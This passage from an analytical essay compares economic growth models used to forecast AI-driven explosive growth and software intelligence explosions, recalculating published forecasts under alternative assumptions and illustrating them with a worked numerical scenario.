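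Such records are still missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Data on efficiency growth would reduce the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation.

The alternative is to wait and see whether progress accelerates, but the evidence might arrive late. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady growth, using the values from Chan and colleagues that give an r of about 1.4. Their observer sees every new idea as it arrives, knows how fast ideas arrived at the start, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error. If each idea improves software by 1 percent, the observer needs to see 130 ideas, which takes about seven months and leaves ten months before the model's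 singularity. If each idea doubles software efficiency, the observer needs only nine ideas, but they take 17 months to arrive and leave less than two months.

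## What published forecasts assume, and how far their results depend on it

Forecasters have had to choose a growth model and values for its parameters without waiting for better measurements. The older forecasts are about the world economy, while most of the newer ones are about AI software after AI systems have taken over AI research.

### Forecasts for the world economy

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely explosive growth is before 2100. The report defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double the world economy in less than three years.

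He began with two trends that point in different directions. Output per person in the richest countries has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth in total world output has accelerated for ten thousand years, taking thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. A curve that his colleague David Roodman fitted to the longer record reaches infinity by 2047.

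Davidson used growth theory to decide how far to trust each trend. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After that, people had fewer children as they grew richer, and this feedback loop broke. AI workers could restore it, because output can pay for more of them. He also considered whether growth stopped accelerating because the returns to research fell more steeply in the twentieth century. He thinks this is probably wrong, since in several growth models an expanding population would have kept growth accelerating even with the diminishing returns economists have measured.

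He puts about 75 percent probability on the view that population growth ultimately explains the steady economic growth since 1900, as semi-endogenous models imply. His main reason is the knife-edge problem. He cites a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of endogenous models can produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value.

Peretto's model, in which new firms absorb the extra research, avoids that problem, but Davidson finds two of its implications implausible. It implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated, and that banning new firms would send output to infinity. Even so, the model made him slightly more inclined to expect steady growth, because some other market force might have a similar balancing effect.

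The 75 percent matters less to Davidson's headline result than one might expect. If machines can replace workers in every job, semi-endogenous models and older models in which technology improves at a fixed, unexplained rate both predict explosive growth for realistic parameter values. The choice of model family mainly affects his forecast for a world without such AI. Population growth is slowing, so a semi-endogenous model implies that growth in income per person will slow too. Davidson considers this the most likely outcome if AI can't replace workers in every job.

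His probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10 percent. He multiplies a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. The second probability is low mostly because of possible bottlenecks, such as essential tasks that people still have to do, regulation and slow physical experiments. Economists in a survey he cites were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, though the survey gave them no information about AI.

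Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used the same 30 percent threshold in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Their key parameter is α, the weight in production of inputs that the economy can accumulate, including AI workers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of both forecasts, they took r = 0.32 from the work of Bloom and colleagues and found that growth explodes if α is above 0.68. The condition for the loop between ideas and output gives the same figure. With θ = 1 and machines doing all the research, the condition is

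r/(1−α) > 1, or α > 1 − r = 0.68

Capital's weight, α, is now about a third. If AI could replace nearly all labour, α would be close to 1, far from the value at which the result would change.

The Foundation calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions, but the result holds for every α between 0.68 and 1. The Foundation also expects r to fall towards zero as AI workers multiply, in which case no α below 1 would produce explosive growth. But an r of 0.32 already reflects the falling productivity of research, since r would be infinite if research productivity stayed constant. The Foundation would need evidence that returns will fall faster than they have so far.

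Its more serious objection comes from second-wave models, in which increasing returns in each business don't add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria might have increasing returns because more sales pay for better methods, which bring in more sales. But eventually its customers tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and what the owner has learned about pizza is of little use for making them.

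The Foundation itself forecasts a temporary acceleration that could be dramatic but would probably never reach sustained growth of 30 percent. Its forecast relies on work by Thomas Philippon, who argues that technology adds a constant amount to productivity each year rather than a constant percentage. Philippon finds only one break in this pattern in 130 years of US data, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. On this view, AI would increase the yearly amount, so percentage growth would rise and then fade. The idea production function also adds a constant amount each year when φ = 0 and the workforce stays the same size.

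Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power and algorithms improve AI, a model of automation, and a growth model that Epoch describes as semi-endogenous. Investment depends on the returns it brings, and rapid expansion has extra costs. GATE is an interactive tool whose results depend on the parameters and policies the user chooses, but every scenario uses the same semi-endogenous growth model.

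### Forecasts for AI software

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. They ignored regulation and other human obstacles, and they describe the work as a rough research note.

| Feedback loop | Their view of r | Chance that it sustains acceleration |
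|---|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| AI designs better chips | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

For software, they rely mainly on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2. Its distribution, from 0.4 to 3.6, puts 58 percent of the probability above 1, close to the round 50 percent in the table.

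Their figure for chip design starts from an r of 5 for all research inputs. They reduce it to 3 because AI would supply only the thinking, which they put at 60 percent of those inputs. They then double it to 6 because a laboratory with better chips can train more capable systems as well as run more of them. Finally, they lower it to 4 because the easier improvements get used up, then slightly below 4 because some experts believe current chip technology is near its limits.

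The third loop, in which robots build robots, depends least on the choice of growth model. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which already gives constant returns. Any improvement in robot technology then pushes total returns above 1, whether φ is 1 or far below it, unless scarce raw materials cancel the gain. The software loop has no such physical copying, so it depends entirely on the returns to research.

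When several loops run together, their r values add up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip design together, and at about 90 percent for all three loops. These figures aren't much higher than the highest single-loop figures because the loops share some weaknesses. For instance, if greater intelligence did not help much with research, that would weaken all three loops.

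Forethought, which published the note, has also estimated how large a software explosion would be. In Davidson and Houlden's semi-endogenous model, the result depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far software is from its physical limits. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are conditional on AI that can do all AI research.

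Forecasters who don't start from a growth model have been more cautious, at least about the near future. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 pilot study in which METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8 percent. These estimates can be consistent with Forethought's 60 percent. If the chance of tripling the pace after full automation is about 60 percent, as Forethought's estimate suggests, and the pace wouldn't triple otherwise, then the experts' 20 percent implies a one-in-three chance that full automation happens early enough to affect growth by 2029.

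The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as doing all coding and far surpassing the best people at almost every mental task. It replaced the models behind the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. An assumption about partial automation can therefore change a forecast by years, even if the assumed returns to ideas stay the same.

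The most recent papers are the most explicit about what they assume. Chan and colleagues, whose calculation uses an r of about 1.4, warn that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Models with φ = 1 have no record of success at high growth rates either.

### Putting φ = 1 into the published results

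Most of these forecasts can be recalculated with φ = 1 and everything else the same. The last column of the table contains rough recalculations, which all leave out bottlenecks and which the forecasters didn't make themselves.

| Forecast | Key parameter | Published result | Result with φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | How fully AI can replace workers | More than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Similar, but growth without advanced AI need not slow down |
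| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) | α, with r = 0.32 | Explosive growth if α is above 0.68 | Explosive growth at any α, if machines do some of the research |
| Davidson and colleagues (2025), software loop | r of about 1 | About 50% chance of acceleration | Certain acceleration |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | r of about 1.4 | Progress ten times as fast after about 17 months | Ten times as fast after about 4 months |
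| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Effect of AI capability on research | About 9% per index point, below the 15% needed | Any effect above zero is enough |

The conclusion reverses only in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet. With φ = 1, progress would already be self-sustaining, because even a small contribution from AI would make growth rise with the level of technology.

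Their theory covers both fully endogenous and semi-endogenous growth. But to apply it to data, they divide by 1−φ, which is impossible if φ is 1, so their calibration assumes semi-endogenous growth.

### Why nearly all of them are semi-endogenous

Trammell wrote in 2025 that, as far as he knew, members of the effective altruism community had almost always used semi-endogenous models, whether to predict the effects of AI or for any other purpose. Many of these forecasters take part in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Trammell's examples include Davidson's 2021 report, the 2025 models from Forethought and Epoch, and his own survey with Korinek.

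Trammell worries that this is partly an accident. Charles Jones, the main proponent of semi-endogenous growth, has long been interested in AI and the long-term future. Several of the researchers who took up the subject, including Davidson and Trammell himself, happened to find his approach convincing. Many growth theorists still believe the second-wave account.

The forecasts come from overlapping groups of people, which supports his worry. Davidson wrote the 2021 report and is an author of both Forethought works above, the network model and the paper by Chan and colleagues. He and Daniel Eth also wrote Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Korinek, who reviewed drafts of the 2021 report, is also an author of the network model and of the paper by Chan and colleagues. Trammell,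 who reviewed drafts too, is an author of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Jones commented on the report. Agreement among these works about the right family of growth models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent works would be.

The assumption may be right despite its accidental origin. Davidson compared the rival theories before he settled on 75 percent, and the knife-edge problem counts against φ = 1. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. But Davidson's 75 percent concerns the causes of growth in income per person since 1900. Nobody has made a comparable assessment for AI software, where the record is much shorter and the evidence can't yet rule out φ = 1.

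Giving the second-wave account more weight would raise some forecasts and lower others. Trammell thinks the account widens the range of possible outcomes, with growth accelerating slowly if there is a limit on how fast any team can work, or becoming extremely fast if automated researchers coordinate on a few products.

### One scenario in six versions

As an illustration, suppose that software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. AI then takes over all research and makes the effective workforce ten times larger. The stock of chips stays fixed from that moment, λ is 0.5, and nothing else limits research.

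Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10 a year. A tenfold workforce multiplies this by 10^0.5, so growth just after automation is

g1 = ln 3 × 10^0.5 ≈ 3.47 a year

Let x be software efficiency as a multiple of its level at automation. The growth rate is then g1 x^s, where

- s = λ + φ − 1 if better software adds researchers;
- s = φ − 1 if the workforce stays at its new size.

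Solving for x as in the earlier sections gives

x(t) = (1 − s g1 t)^(−1/s)

This becomes ordinary exponential growth, e^(g1 t), if s is zero, and has a singularity at t = 1/(s g1) if s is positive. With λ = 0.5, an r of 1.2 means φ = 0.58, and an r of 0.7 means φ = 0.29.

| Model | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, software adds researchers | 3.1-fold | Past the singularity | – | Singularity after 0.58 years |
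| φ = 1, fixed workforce | 2.4-fold | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | Steady growth |
| r = 1.2, software adds researchers | 2.5-fold | 60-fold | 32,000-fold | Singularity after 3.5 years |
| r = 1.2, fixed workforce | 2.1-fold | 8.6-fold | 26-fold | Growth slows |
| r = 0.7, software adds researchers | 2.2-fold | 13-fold | 70-fold | Growth slows |
| r = 0.7, fixed workforce | 2.0-fold | 5.7-fold | 12-fold | Growth slows |

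Without automation, a year of progress at the old pace would have been a threefold gain.

After three months, efficiency has at least doubled in every version, but it hasn't risen much more than threefold in any of them. After six months, less than a month before the singularity, the gain is 58-fold in the first row and less than sevenfold in all the others.

Whether a model includes feedback matters as much as whether it is fully endogenous or semi-endogenous. At the end of the first year, the semi-endogenous model with r = 1.2 and feedback is ahead of the fully endogenous model with a fixed workforce, the opposite of what a forecaster would expect from the model types alone.

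### Whether the family is the crux

The choice of model family determines whether the returns to research, r, must meet any condition for a software loop on fixed chips to avoid slowing down. In a semi-endogenous model, evidence that r is 0.7 would be a good reason to expect a slowdown, but in a fully endogenous model r is infinite for every positive λ, so there could be no such evidence. Forecasters who chose different families would therefore also disagree about which measurements matter.

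Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be above or below 1 should give acceleration a 50 percent chance. Giving φ = 1 a 10 percent chance raises this only to 55 percent. The effect on timing is more worrying. In the scenario, φ = 1 leads to a singularity after seven months, when even the faster semi-endogenous version is still three years from one.

However, φ is continuous, and the two families of models meet at φ = 1. Moving slightly below that point changes the result little. In the scenario with feedback, lowering φ from 1 to 0.9 delays the singularity only from 6.9 months to 8.6. It comes after 14 months at φ = 0.75, where r = 2, and after 41 months at φ = 0.58. The important threshold is φ = 0.5, where r = 1, well inside the semi-endogenous family. A forecaster who assumes a semi-endogenous model with φ between 0.3 and 0.9 has therefore left most of the question open.

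Whether r is above or below 1 makes less difference in the first year than the words "explosion" and "slowdown" suggest. With feedback, the 60-fold gain at r = 1.2 equals 3.7 years of progress at the old pace, and the 13-fold gain at r = 0.7 equals 2.4 years. In this scenario, an r of about 0.94 is enough to reach Forethought's benchmark of three years of progress in one year, so a forecaster can expect that much progress without believing that the feedback loop sustains itself.

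The initial size of the workforce can matter more than r. If automation made it a hundred times larger instead of ten, r = 0.7 would give 5.1 years of progress in the first year, more than r = 1.2 gives with a tenfold workforce. But the threshold also affects the results sooner when the workforce is larger. With a hundredfold increase, r = 1.2 would give 27 years of progress in the first year and a singularity a month later. The value of r therefore matters more in extreme scenarios than in mild ones.

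Epoch AI points out that the conventional model predicts an explosion from past growth rates alone, and that a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel adds another parameter. Both model families in the scenario table omit that parameter.

Bottlenecks can outweigh the family and the value of r together. Suppose that experiments need scarce computing power, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 as in the earlier examples, so that extra labour can at most double research effort. With feedback, the first-year gains become:

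| | No bottleneck | Computing power is a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | Past the singularity | 4.5-fold |
| r = 1.2 | 60-fold | 3.2-fold |
| r = 0.7 | 13-fold | 2.8-fold |

With the bottleneck added, the fully endogenous model makes less progress than the slowest semi-endogenous model without it. On these numbers, a forecaster would learn more about the first year from a good estimate of σ than from settling which family of models is right.

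Software can also contain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can help improve. If each process uses half of the computing power and the one AI can improve becomes infinitely efficient, the system becomes only twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. AI will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

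They also separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. The narrow ability could accelerate without the broad ones if, for example, the broad ones depend on data available only from the outside world. A singularity in the first row of the scenario table might then have modest effects outside the laboratory. Growth models with a single measure of technology can't represent this outcome, whatever the value of φ.

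Defenders of second-wave models can object that the choice between models depends on more than the value of φ. Their models also have φ = 1 for each product, as in the first row, but they differ in where the additional researchers go. If the ten-times-larger workforce were spread over ten times as many software components, each component would improve no faster than before. With ε = 4, the added variety would give a one-time gain of 2.2-fold, and software would then continue to triple every year. If better software kept adding both researchers and components, software would grow at a steady rate of about fivefold a year.

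With the same φ and λ, software either reaches a singularity in seven months or never accelerates. A forecaster could not tell which to expect by measuring φ on a single product, because the outcome depends on whether laboratories assign additional AI researchers to existing systems or to new ones. Since laboratories can assign AI researchers as they like, the past behaviour of human researchers may be a poor guide to that choice, even if the second-wave account of economic history is right.
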